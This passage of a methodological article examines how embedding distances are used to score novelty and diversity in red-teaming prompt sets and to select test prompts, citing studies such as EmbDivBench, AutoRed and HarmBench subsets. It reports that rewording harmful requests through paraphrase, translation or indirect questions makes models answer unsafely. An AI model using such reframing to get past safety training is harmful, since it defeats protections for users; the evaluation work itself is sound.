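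Without the matching, the signal would have looked much stronger. Kadadekar also scored each response using only the embedding of its prompt, which contains no information about how the model answered. On the full datasets, this reached an AUC of 0.713–0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.780–0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. After matching, it fell to 0.522–0.531 on BeaverTails and exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A builder who shows that embeddings separate harmful prompts from harmless ones may also be measuring a difference in topic. A fair test compares harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic.

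### A framing can move every prompt in the same way

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, studied 13 rewritings that change the form of a prompt but keep its intent, for example by asking for the answer in a different format. For each one, they collected 50 to 200 prompts before and after rewriting and looked for a simple rule that predicts the new vector from the old:

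new vector = αx + b

Here α is a single number that scales the vector and b is a fixed shift. Both depend on the rewriting, but not on the prompt. In seven language models, Wang and colleagues fitted the rule to 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The average R², the share of variation in the new vectors that the rule explains, was between 0.81 and 0.90. With the shift alone, it was between 0.54 and 0.71.

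If two prompts x and y both get this rewriting, the shift cancels out of the difference between them:

‖(αx + b) − (αy + b)‖ = α‖x − y‖

The shift separates each rewritten prompt from its original. As an invented example, suppose a set has 100 plain requests, all at least 0.9 apart, and a rewriting with an α of 0.8 moves each by 0.5. The rewritten prompts are then at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from one another. If each one's nearest neighbour is its own original, all 100 get a novelty score of 0.5. A filter that accepts anything more than 0.4 from the existing set would double the set without adding any new harms.

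These vectors are not the output of a sentence encoder. They are averages of the token vectors after the first of each language model's many layers, and averaging probably explains much of the result. If a rewriting adds m tokens to a prompt of n tokens, and the vectors of the original tokens barely change, then

new average = n/(n + m) · old average + m/(n + m) · average of the added tokens

This is the same rule, with α = n/(n + m). Adding 10 fixed tokens to a 30-token prompt gives an α of 0.75. Later layers mix information between tokens, so the rule should work less well there. One test by Wang and colleagues supports this. A rewriting and its reversal should have opposite shifts, and in the first layer, the cosine between them after flipping one was at least 0.887 in every model. With averages from the last layer, which are closer to what many sentence encoders use, the lowest cosine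 in each model ranged from 0.43 to 0.98. Combinations of rewritings also fitted the rule less well, with an R² of about 0.55. A shared shift is therefore plausible for sentence encoders that average their tokens, but its size still needs to be measured.

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) suggest that harm and framing are hard to separate completely. They built a set of 6,269 prompts in which the same goal appears under many framings and the same framing appears with many goals. They then trained a small network to split a language model's internal state into a goal part and a framing part, which an ordinary encoder is not trained to do. In the four models in their main results, the goal explained 30–37% of the variance in the goal part, but the framing still explained 12–18%. In the framing part, the framing explained 22–29% and the goal 18–20%.

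### A crossed test

A builder can measure the balance between harm and framing before relying on an encoder. The test needs several harms and several framings, with a prompt for every combination. *MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, already varies six framings while keeping the harmful intent fixed. For each prompt, the builder changes only the harm and measures the distance, then changes only the framing and measures again. The result is

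harm share = share of comparisons in which the harm change gives the larger distance

A value of 1 means harm always matters more to the encoder, 0 means framing always does, and 0.5 means neither dominates.

Combining three mild harms (a fake review, a forged parking permit and a rigged raffle) with three framings (a direct request, a short story and a staff training exercise) gives nine prompts. Each prompt is compared with the two that differ only in harm and the two that differ only in framing, which makes 36 comparisons in total. The cosine distances below are invented and, for simplicity, the same for all three harms.

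| Starting framing | Distance when the harm changes | Distances when the framing changes | Harm change is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.70 | 0.45 (story), 0.50 (exercise) | 12 of 12 |
| Story | 0.30 | 0.45 (direct), 0.40 (exercise) | 0 of 12 |
| Exercise | 0.35 | 0.50 (direct), 0.40 (story) | 0 of 12 |

The harm share is 12/36, or 33%. This would not be visible from the average distances, which are 0.45 for both kinds of change. The breakdown by framing is the most useful part because it shows that this imaginary encoder's distances identify new harms well among direct requests but poorly among stories. If the set contains only the story about a fake review, a direct request for the same fake review scores 0.45, while a story about a rigged raffle scores 0.30. The builder would therefore choose the old harm in a new framing over the new harm.

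The choice of harms can decide the result. An encoder may easily separate fraud from weapons, because they differ in topic, but fail to separate two kinds of fraud. The builder should therefore report results for closely related harms separately from those for distant ones. Wording needs similar care, because changing the framing usually changes far more words than changing the harm. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to make controlled changes of meaning, by converting a sentence into a graph of its meaning, editing the graph and generating a new sentence from it.

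Two extra sets of prompts help explain a low harm share. One rewords each prompt without changing its harm or framing, which shows how much distance wording alone produces. The other adds neutral text to the direct requests until they are as long as the stories. If the neutral text moves the requests as far as the story does, the encoder is probably responding to length or dilution rather than the fictional scenario. Someone also has to check that each prompt is still a request for the intended harm. Because the 36 comparisons reuse only nine prompts, they are not independent. A real test needs more harms and framings, and its error estimate should resample whole harms and whole framings.

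The crossed set also lets the builder try to correct for framing. If a framing shifts the embedding of every prompt that uses it in roughly the same way, subtracting the average embedding of those prompts should remove the shift. *Steering beyond Language* does something similar for languages, by estimating the directions that reflect language and removing them. The subtraction works best when every framing appears with the same harms. If a framing appears with only one harm, its average also reflects that harm, and subtracting it would remove the difference between harms that the builder wants to keep.

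### New framings are still worth testing

One could reply that a safety tester should want new framings, since a model may refuse a direct request but comply with a disguised one. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this. They wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five forms: the standard wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They then tested every version on five models released in 2024 and 2025.

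Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Random variation doesn't explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues ran the standard wording five times on two of the models, no response changed from safe to unsafe. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and when a single form had a statistically significant effect, it usually made the model safer. Testing only the worst form for each model would still have missed unsafe responses to 3–13% of the requests.

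Rewording also made the models refuse harmless prompts. On a separate set of these, the models refused 6–18% in at least one new form after answering the standard form. Zhou and colleagues think rewording may make models less consistent in general, rather than only weakening their safety training. Either way, a test set with one wording per harm shows only part of how a model behaves.

So a distance score that favours new framings can still be useful, as long as they aren't reported as new harms. Forty harms in five framings make 200 prompts, but they provide less evidence than 200 separate harms. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 12–28% of requests got an unsafe response in at least one of the five forms. If the forms had failed independently, the figure would have been 26–58%. To keep the two distinct, a builder can label each prompt with its harm and its framing, then report the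 number of harms and the number of framings beside any distance score.

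## Scoring the diversity of a whole set

A diversity score reduces all the distances in a prompt set to one number, so a builder can claim that one set is more varied than another. Su and colleagues collected 21 such scores for embeddings and found that their names are often confusing. For example, "Remote-Clique" is the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. Two scores can rank the same sets in opposite orders, even with the same encoder.

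### Seven formulas and three prompts

Suppose a set has n prompts, with embeddings of length 1. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of prompts i and j, and let dᵢⱼ = 1 − sᵢⱼ be their cosine distance. The most widely used score is

mean pairwise distance = average of dᵢⱼ over all pairs

It is the distance to expect between two prompts picked at random. Chamfer distance uses only each prompt's closest neighbour:

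Chamfer distance = (1/n) Σᵢ min dᵢⱼ, over all j ≠ i

This measure is the average nearest-neighbour novelty score over the set. It is 0 if every prompt has an exact copy in the set, even if the prompts cover many subjects.

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of links that connects all the prompts. Its length is

tree length = Σ dᵢⱼ, over the n − 1 links in the network

Unlike Chamfer distance, it includes the gaps between clusters, because the network has to cross them.

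The next two scores start from K, the n × n table of all the cosines:

log-determinant = ln det(K + εI)

The determinant of K is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. An exact copy flattens this shape, so its volume becomes zero. The small constant ε, which is 10⁻⁶ in the tests by Su and colleagues, keeps the logarithm finite. (Some builders also use this volume to select prompts.)

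Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. They add up to 1, and each is the share of the embeddings' total squared length along one of several perpendicular directions. If the shares are equal, the score is the number of directions, so people read it as the effective number of different prompts. The score can't exceed the number of embedding dimensions, which is 384 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, even if the set has thousands of prompts.

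DCScore treats each prompt as its own class and calculates how confidently a classifier based on similarity would assign it to that class:

DCScore = Σᵢ [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The score can in principle range from 1 to n, but the temperature τ limits the range. With τ = 1, the setting Su and colleagues used, even 10,000 prompts with perpendicular embeddings score only 2.72.

Graph Entropy turns each prompt's distances to the others into shares, and measures how even the shares are:

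pᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ
Graph Entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ

An example with three prompts shows how the Vendi Score depends on the encoder. If the three embeddings are perpendicular to each other, the eigenvalues used for the score are all 1/3, and the score is 3.00. If two embeddings are identical and the third is perpendicular to them, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. If the prompts are unrelated but a shared offset in a crowded encoder gives every pair a cosine of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.867, 0.067 and 0.067, and the score is 1.62. Three unrelated prompts can therefore score lower than a set with an exact duplicate when the two sets are embedded with different encoders.

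| Score | All perpendicular | Two identical, one perpendicular | Unrelated, but every cosine is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Chamfer distance | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Tree length | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Log-determinant | 0.00 | −13.12 | −2.26 |
| Vendi Score | 3.00 | 1.89 | 1.62 |
| DCScore (τ = 1) | 1.73 | 1.42 | 1.14 |
| Graph Entropy | 2.08 | 0.69 | 2.08 |

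Only the log-determinant and Graph Entropy score the unrelated prompts higher than the set with the duplicate. Graph Entropy is the same in the first and last columns because multiplying all the distances by one factor doesn't change the shares. A shared offset therefore doesn't affect it. For the same reason, it can't distinguish three unrelated prompts from three near-copies that are equally far from one another.

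In a large set, Graph Entropy is approximately

n · [ln(n − 1) − v/2]

where v is the relative variance of a prompt's distances to the others, averaged over all prompts. That is the quantity that goes to zero when distances concentrate. Random noise in hundreds of dimensions would therefore get close to the highest possible Graph Entropy.

### What the average distance leaves out

For embeddings of length 1, the mean pairwise distance depends only on the size of the set and the length of its average embedding μ:

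mean cosine = (n‖μ‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

Two sets can have the same mean pairwise distance even if their prompts cluster differently. Suppose one set of 100 prompts consists of ten requests with perpendicular embeddings, each copied ten times. In a second set, all 100 requests differ, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 1/11. Both sets have a mean pairwise distance of 0.91, but the first has a Vendi Score of 10 and a Chamfer distance of 0, while the second has a Vendi Score of 87 and a Chamfer distance of 0.91.

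Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues, in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, make the same criticism of average similarity, that it doesn't distinguish a clustered set from an evenly spread one. They propose that adding an exact copy should leave a diversity score unchanged and that adding a new item should never lower it.

The Vendi Score doesn't meet these requirements either. Two prompts with perpendicular embeddings, A and B, have a Vendi Score of 2.00. Adding a copy of A lowers it to 1.89, and adding a copy of B as well brings it back to 2.00, although neither copy contains anything new. A builder can raise the score by deleting prompts or by copying prompts on rare subjects.

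The drop to 1.89 is a fault if the score is meant to measure coverage, because copies don't reduce the number of harms that a test set covers. But copies do give one harm more weight in the overall failure rate, and the drop reflects that imbalance.

### EmbDivBench

To compare the 21 scores, Su and colleagues built EmbDivBench, a benchmark made of sets whose diversity they controlled. It follows a 2007 framework by Andy Stirling that divides diversity into variety, balance and disparity. In a safety test set, variety would be the number of harms, balance would be how evenly the prompts are divided among them, and disparity would be how different the harms are from one another.

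For each component, Su and colleagues made a series of five sets, each with 10,000 items, and tried to change only that component. Variety rises from 10 categories to 50. Balance ranges from 50 equal categories to a case in which one category holds half the items and the next four hold another 30%. For disparity, every set has 50 categories, but the number of broader groups they come from varies from 10 to 50. They judged each score by the rank correlation between its ordering of the five sets and the correct one, averaged over five random versions of each series. Swapping two neighbouring sets lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

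The benchmark has two tiers. In the simulated tier, the items are vectors of 384 numbers drawn from Gaussian clusters, with no text or encoder involved. In the natural tier, the items are Wikipedia sentences embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The categories are topics such as anthropology, and the groups are broader domains such as the humanities.

Six scores had average correlations of at least 0.9 on each of the three components in the simulated tier, with little variation between versions. None did so on Wikipedia. Mean pairwise distance was one of the six, but its average correlation on Wikipedia was only about half as high. The log-determinant fell from 1.00 to 0.24 on disparity, the hardest component in both tiers. Graph Entropy had the highest average across the three components on Wikipedia, at 0.88, compared with 0.82 for Chamfer distance and 0.77 for the Vendi Score.

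No score met Su and colleagues' standard for isolating a single component, which was a correlation of at least 0.9 on that component and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the other two. A builder therefore can't tell from a rise in any of these scores whether the set has gained new harms, become more evenly divided or replaced similar harms with dissimilar ones.

They advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They recommend Chamfer distance or tree length for variety, Graph Entropy for balance, and tree length for disparity. If no component matters more than the others, they suggest Graph Entropy as the first choice and the Vendi Score as the second.

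### How far the benchmark applies to prompts

The simulated tier is much easier than any real prompt set. Under Su and colleagues' settings, two items in the same category are typically about 14 units apart, items from different categories in the same group about 540, and items from different groups about 2,800. Clusters this tight rarely overlap, so the high simulated correlations mainly show that a formula works when the embeddings are ideal.

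Label noise is one of several possible causes of the drop on Wikipedia. One author checked 750 sentences and found that 134 (17.9%) gave no evidence of their assigned topic. A sentence filed under "Prisons", for example, was about where an inventor studied electronics. The noise was about equally common at all five levels of each component, so it shouldn't affect one end of a series more than the other, but it could still lower every correlation.

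Su and colleagues also note that anisotropy and hubness may explain part of the drop. They suggest drawing the simulated vectors with the same covariance as real sentence embeddings to show how much of the drop comes from the geometry alone.

The choice of topics may have made the natural tier easier. Su and colleagues selected domains and topics by embedding candidate names with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and repeatedly picking the name farthest from those already chosen, so an encoder already places the categories far apart. Harms in a safety set, such as two kinds of fraud, can be much closer together. The benchmark has no safety prompts, and it uses English sentences of 100 to 300 characters, so it doesn't cover long role-play prompts.

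Graph Entropy's first place also depends on where the variety series begins. Suppose 100 prompts concern one subject and every pair is 0.5 apart. All the distances are equal, so Graph Entropy is at its maximum, 459.5. If half the prompts are replaced with prompts on a second subject, 0.5 from one another and 1 from the first group, the set becomes more varied and its mean pairwise distance rises from 0.50 to 0.75. But Graph Entropy falls to 453.9 because the distances are now uneven. EmbDivBench could not detect this problem because its series begins at ten categories.

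A test on real text shows a similar dip. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) describe it in their paper on *emb-diversity*, a software tool that calculates 22 of these scores. They started with 1,000 lines of news, then added three other sources one at a time while keeping the total at 1,000 lines.

| Sources | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance | Graph Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.10 | 0.812 | 6,898.4 |
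| News, arXiv abstracts | 137.60 | 0.917 | 6,897.5 |
| News, arXiv abstracts, GitHub | 178.77 | 0.941 | 6,900.9 |
| News, arXiv abstracts, GitHub, YouTube | 202.67 | 0.952 | 6,902.2 |

Graph Entropy rises by less than 0.1% from one source to four, and it falls slightly when the second source is added. Its raw values are therefore hard to interpret, even though it ranked sets best in the benchmark. Subtracting the score from its maximum, n ln(n − 1), makes the differences easier to see. For 1,000 items the maximum is 6,906.8, and the sets with one, two, three and four sources fall short of it by 8.4, 9.3, 5.9 and 4.6, respectively.

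A builder should also compare sets of equal size. Graph Entropy and tree length are sums, so they generally grow with the set. Chamfer distance tends to shrink, because each prompt in a larger set is more likely to have a close neighbour. Drawing several random samples of the same size from each set solves this problem and shows how much the scores vary by chance. The builder should sample without replacement, because the usual bootstrap samples with replacement and would put exact copies of prompts in each sample.

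### PLDiv and human judgement

EmbDivBench compares scores with categories instead of people's opinions. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a new score and test it against human ratings. The score comes from topology. Imagine a ball growing around each embedding, so that separate clusters merge as the balls meet. PLDiv records the distance at which each merger happens. In its basic form, these distances are the links of the minimum spanning tree, and

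PLDiv = ¼ Σ d²ᵢⱼ, over the n − 1 links

PLDiv is therefore closely related to tree length, but squaring the link lengths gives long links far more weight. One link of length 1 counts as much as 25 links of length 0.2, so a single garbled prompt far from the rest can contribute as much as a cluster of useful variants. Squaring also makes PLDiv more sensitive to crowding. With cosine distance, the three perpendicular prompts score 0.50 and the three unrelated prompts from the crowded encoder score 0.02.

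The human ratings come from a 2021 dataset by Tevet and Berant. Raters judged the diversity of sets of ten short texts on a five-point scale. The texts came from three tasks: completing a story, replying in a dialogue and continuing a three-word prompt. Ba and colleagues embedded about 200 sets per task with five encoders and compared PLDiv with the Vendi Score, DCScore and MagArea. PLDiv did well on dialogue replies and prompt continuations, but worse than some of the others on stories.

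Exact copies seem to explain the exception. Of the 203 story sets, 118 contained at least one repeated text, and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of distinct texts. An exact copy adds nothing to PLDiv, because the link to it has length zero. When Ba and colleagues kept only the 85 story sets without copies, PLDiv had the highest correlation with human ratings for all five encoders.

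However, PLDiv's correlations, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.63, were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the Vendi Score's. With 85 sets, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07. Ba and colleagues also chose this comparison after seeing the first results. Even at 0.63, PLDiv accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the ratings, so none of these scores can replace human ratings.

In another experiment, closer to building a test set, Ba and colleagues took 400 instructions from Dolly-15K, a public collection, and replaced up to 75% of them with "near-duplicates" of the rest. PLDiv fell from 115.5 to 92.7, and it tracked the share of original instructions more closely than the other scores they tested. But the replacements had an average cosine of only about 0.5 with the instructions they were meant to duplicate, far below the typical duplicate-filter threshold of 0.85 or 0.95. (Random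 pairs from the same category averaged about 0.1.) Ba and colleagues also used the same encoder to choose the replacements and compute the distances. The experiment therefore shows that PLDiv responds when embeddings move closer together, but it is weaker evidence that PLDiv detects prompts a person would call redundant.

### Changing the encoder

A diversity score depends on what its encoder captures, so two encoders can give opposite impressions of the same texts. Su and colleagues also used their tool to compare about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same topics. They embedded the essays with a general-purpose encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, and with an encoder trained to detect writing style.

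| Score | People, general encoder | Models, general encoder | People, style encoder | Models, style encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two collections look almost equally diverse with the general encoder, but with the style encoder the mean pairwise distance is four times as large for the human essays. Both results can be right, because the essays may cover similar content in very different styles. Anyone who calls a prompt set "diverse" therefore needs to say what kind of diversity the encoder captures.

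The best score can also depend on the encoder, even among encoders meant for the same purpose. In EmbDivBench, Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia tests with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5-Mistral. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM but reasonable on both with Qwen3. With E5-Mistral, it was strong on balance and weak on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM and 0.50 with Qwen3. Averaged over the three encoders, the correlation on disparity was 0.61 for Graph Entropy and 0.70 for tree length, so EmbDivBench recommends tree length for that component.

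Most scores improved with Qwen3. That may be partly because the topics had been chosen using the same encoder, so its embeddings were especially likely to separate them.

Large differences in diversity between sets can persist when the encoder changes. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of getting a language model to produce scientific ideas. In some of them, several copies of the model debate before choosing an answer. They used the Vendi Score to measure the variety of five answers to the same request, so the score could range from 1 to 5. They then recalculated it with four other encoders, three of which appear below.

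| Method | MiniLM | Jina-v3 | Qwen3 | BGE-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 2.54 | 2.20 | 2.33 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary debate | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.36 | 1.63 |
| Creative-MAD | 3.04 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 1.86 |

Creative-MAD, the paper's own method, ranked first with all five encoders. The rankings of the six methods were similar across encoders, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 between MiniLM and the others. But the absolute scores varied so much that the most diverse method scored lower with BGE-base than the least diverse method did with MiniLM, so scores from papers that used different encoders can't be meaningfully compared.

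Smaller differences were less stable. One of the paper's main findings is that ordinary debate makes answers less diverse than asking a single model. This holds with four of the encoders but reverses with Qwen3, where debate scores 2.36 and a single model scores 2.33.

Creative-MAD's lead is also partly built in, because the method uses embedding distance to produce diversity as well as to measure it. During a debate, it shows each copy of the model the answers whose embeddings are farthest from that copy's own. However, in a pilot with 40 requests, people judged Creative-MAD's set of answers more varied than that of ordinary debate 35 times.

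This is a single comparison on one creative task, with no safety prompts. It suggests a simple check for red-team sets: recalculating the score with two or three unrelated encoders and reporting only the differences that have the same direction with every encoder.

### Reading the scores in red-teaming papers

*AutoRed* generates attack prompts from descriptions of imaginary people instead of rewriting existing harmful requests. To show that this produces more variety, it reports an average diversity score based on the cosine similarity between pairs of prompts embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

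| Prompt set | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard (820 prompts) | 0.83 |
| AutoRed-Medium (6,342 prompts) | 0.80 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.67 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.65 |
| AutoDAN | 0.50 |
| GCG | 0.47 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.29 |

The gaps are large and the encoder is the same throughout, so the table is good evidence that AutoRed's prompts are less alike as texts than the other methods' prompts. *AutoRed* attributes the low scores of CodeChameleon, AutoDAN and GCG largely to templates and fixed ways of altering prompts. If so, part of the difference is in framing and wording. A template that appears in every prompt makes every pair of prompts more similar, even if the underlying requests involve many different harms. Removing the templates and scoring only those requests would show how much of the gap remains.

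The score is also a poor measure of how many different requests a set contains. If it is one minus the average cosine, then six prompts with perpendicular embeddings, each copied about 137 times, would also score 0.83, so the score alone can't distinguish such a set from AutoRed-Hard. Chamfer distance or the Vendi Score would reveal the repetition, because the copied set would have a Chamfer distance of 0 and a Vendi Score of 6.

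The score also doesn't show which subjects dominate the set. *AutoRed* found that 55% of the personas behind its successful prompts came from healthcare, construction and manufacturing. Personas from different occupations bring different vocabulary, which could increase the distances between prompts for the same kind of harm. Counting the kinds of harm in the set would measure their variety directly. If the prompts have no harm labels, the set's builder could swap personas between requests, where they still make sense, and measure how far the embeddings move.

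PersonaTeaming, which also uses personas, has a different problem. Its score compares the difference vectors between successful attacks and their closest failures, not the attacks themselves. Suppose the distance is Euclidean and every successful attack is 0.6 from its closest failure. If the difference vectors point in unrelated directions, any two of them are about 0.6 × √2, or 0.85, apart. The score is then about 1.4 times the typical distance from a success to its closest failure, and it gives almost no information about how far apart the successful attacks are.

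Such a score can also depend on how often a method fails. A method that rarely fails leaves few unsuccessful prompts, so its successes will tend to be farther from the nearest failure. Comparing each method's attacks with its own failures can therefore give two methods with equally varied attacks different scores because one succeeds more often. A fair comparison would use the same pool of unsuccessful prompts for every method and report the distances between successful attacks separately.

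## Choosing and generating prompts by position in embedding space

Many builders use embedding distances to decide which prompts go into a test set or what a generator should write next, as well as to score the diversity of the finished set. Common selection methods can produce nearly opposite choices from the same embeddings, because some favor prompts unlike all the rest while others favor prompts that resemble as many of the rest as possible.

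### Four selection methods and six prompts

The cosine similarities in this table are invented. Prompts 1 to 5 are mild requests, and prompt 6 is a garbled string.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake five-star review of my café | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2. Invented customer praise for my coffee shop | 0.70 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3. Fake one-star review of my rival's café | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
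| 4. Forged parking permit | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 5. Parking permit with an altered date | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 6. Garbled string | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |

The simplest method removes near-duplicates. It goes through the prompts in order and keeps a prompt x only if

max s(x, y) < t, over all y kept so far

where s is the cosine similarity and t the threshold. With t = 0.65, it keeps prompts 1, 4 and 6. The order matters, because if prompts 2 and 3 come first, both stay (their similarity is only 0.60) and the result is 2, 3, 4 and 6. With t = 0.78, the method removes only prompt 3. That is the one review request that targets a rival, while the rewording in prompt 2 survives.

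Whatever the order, the similarity between any two kept prompts is below the threshold, and every removed prompt has a similarity at or above it with at least one kept prompt. But the builder can't fix the number of prompts in advance, and the same threshold can remove far more prompts with one encoder than with another. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) test a variant that reduces both problems. It measures the similarities of 10,000 random pairs, sets the threshold at a percentile of them, and tries percentiles from 80 to 100 until it can keep enough prompts.

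Farthest-point selection starts with one prompt and repeatedly adds the one with the highest nearest-neighbour novelty score, measured against the prompts chosen so far. Suppose a builder wants two prompts and starts with prompt 1. The cosine distances to prompts 2 to 6 are 0.30, 0.20, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90, so the second choice is prompt 6, the garbled string. Adding a thousand more requests to the set would not change that choice unless one of them was farther from prompt 1.

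The method is a fast approximation to the k-center problem, which is to choose k prompts so that the greatest distance from any prompt to its nearest chosen prompt is as small as possible. Call that greatest distance r. In Euclidean distance, farthest-point selection never leaves r more than twice as large as the best possible value. The k chosen prompts and the prompt still r away from them are all at least r apart. Any other choice of k prompts must cover two of these k + 1 with the same prompt, and no prompt can be closer than r/2 to both. (Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so there the factor is four.)

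Choosing the garbled string is correct by the k-center standard, because choosing prompts 1 and 6 leaves every prompt within 0.75 of a chosen one, whereas choosing 1 and 4 leaves the garbled string 0.85 away. But the standard is flawed in treating coverage of a garbled string as equally important to coverage of a real request.

Some test-set builders want to include outliers. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 scenarios that force a model to trade one value against another. They selected a smaller set using k-center selection on Gemini embeddings because it includes scenarios unlike all the others. They also weighted the distances by how much twelve models disagreed in their answers, so an outlier that every model treats alike gets low priority. Their main result supports the disagreement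 weights more than the distances. All five OpenAI models' answers failed a check against the company's published rules in 1.1% of random scenarios and 5.1% of scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. They did not compare k-center selection with random selection.

Facility location favours typical prompts. Its name comes from the problem of placing depots near customers, and it chooses the set A that maximises

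f(A) = Σᵢ max s(i, j), over all j in A

where the sum runs over every prompt i in the full collection. Each prompt contributes its similarity to the closest chosen prompt. In the example, prompt 1 alone scores 3.15, more than any other single prompt. Adding prompt 4 raises the total by 1.25, because it covers both parking requests, while the garbled string would add only 0.90. Facility location therefore chooses prompts 1 and 4.

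If the builder wants three prompts, however, facility location picks the garbled string third, since it adds 0.85 and no remaining request adds more than 0.30. An outlier covers little besides itself, so it can add at most 1, but a prompt at the centre of a large uncovered group can add much more. Facility location therefore picks outliers only after it has covered the large groups.

Finding the best set exactly is slow, so builders usually add the prompt that raises f the most at each step. If no similarity is negative, this greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible score. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a prompt never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. Under the same condition, the first choice is always the prompt with the highest cosine similarity to the collection's mean embedding. In a safety set, that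 prompt could easily be a vague hub such as "Help me trick someone", whereas farthest-point selection tends to pick anti-hubs.

A determinantal point process, or DPP, chooses sets at random but gives dissimilar sets a higher probability:

P(A) ∝ det(K_A)

where K_A is the table of similarities among the prompts in A. The log-determinant score uses the same determinant, which for two prompts is 1 − s². Prompts 1 and 3 score 0.36, prompts 1 and 4 score 0.91, and prompts 1 and 6 score 0.99.

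Many builders skip the random draw and greedily add the prompt that increases the determinant most. Starting from prompt 1, this again selects the garbled string. A random DPP draw from all 15 pairs in the table would include that string only 39% of the time, close to the 33% for a uniformly random pair. If the similarities are plain dot products or cosines, the determinant is zero for any set with more prompts than the embedding has dimensions, so a builder using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 384 dimensions, can't use it to rank larger sets.

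The best selection method depends on the test set's purpose. A tester looking for strange inputs that break a model may want farthest-point selection, followed by a manual review of the outliers. A tester who wants a small set to give the same failure rate as a large one needs representative prompts, and facility location seems better suited to finding them. Checking whether the failure rates match requires models' answers to the prompts as well as the embeddings.

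### Choosing 50 of 278 HarmBench behaviours

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) needed a small set of harmful requests because testing all 278 in their five HarmBench categories would have taken several days of computing per condition. They compared ten methods of choosing 50, all with the same quota for each category. To do this, they embedded the requests with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and measured how similar each of the 278 was to its closest chosen request, then took the average and the lowest of these similarities. The table shows six of the ten methods.

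| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum for average coverage | 0.631 | 0.236 |
| Greedy facility location | 0.629 | 0.246 |
| k-means clusters, one request from each | 0.621 | 0.244 |
| k-center | 0.571 | 0.261 |
| Random | 0.566 | 0.227 |
| Greedy DPP | 0.566 | 0.257 |

Average coverage is the facility-location score divided by 278, and lowest coverage is the k-center objective expressed as a similarity. Both are computed from the same embeddings used for the selection. Facility location does well in the first column and k-center in the second because each was designed to optimize that measure. The comparison does show that the greedy shortcut works, since it came within 1% of the exact optimum in under 0.01 seconds.

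The gain over random selection is modest in absolute terms. Each of the 50 chosen requests has a similarity of 1 with itself, which adds 0.18 to every average. For the 228 requests left out, the average similarity to the nearest chosen request is about 0.55 with facility location and 0.47 with random selection. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues write that facility location had the highest minimum coverage of all ten methods, but k-center and DPP have higher values in their table.

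The category quotas may matter more than any of these differences. They use HarmBench's labels to guarantee that each broad type of harm appears, so the embeddings affect only which requests are chosen within a type. Nobody tested whether the 50 requests give the same attack success rate as the full 278. A builder could check this by running one attack that takes little compute on all 278 and comparing its overall success rate with its rate on several subsets, including random ones with the same quotas.

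### Judging a selection by models' scores

*Coresets Before Score Sets* applies that kind of test to general benchmarks. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks in five areas, such as coding and mathematics, and scored 18 leading models on them. They then chose 70 to 200 prompts and measured how well each model's average score on those prompts matched its average on the full collection. Success depends on the models' answers, so a method of choosing prompts can't do well merely by optimising the embeddings.

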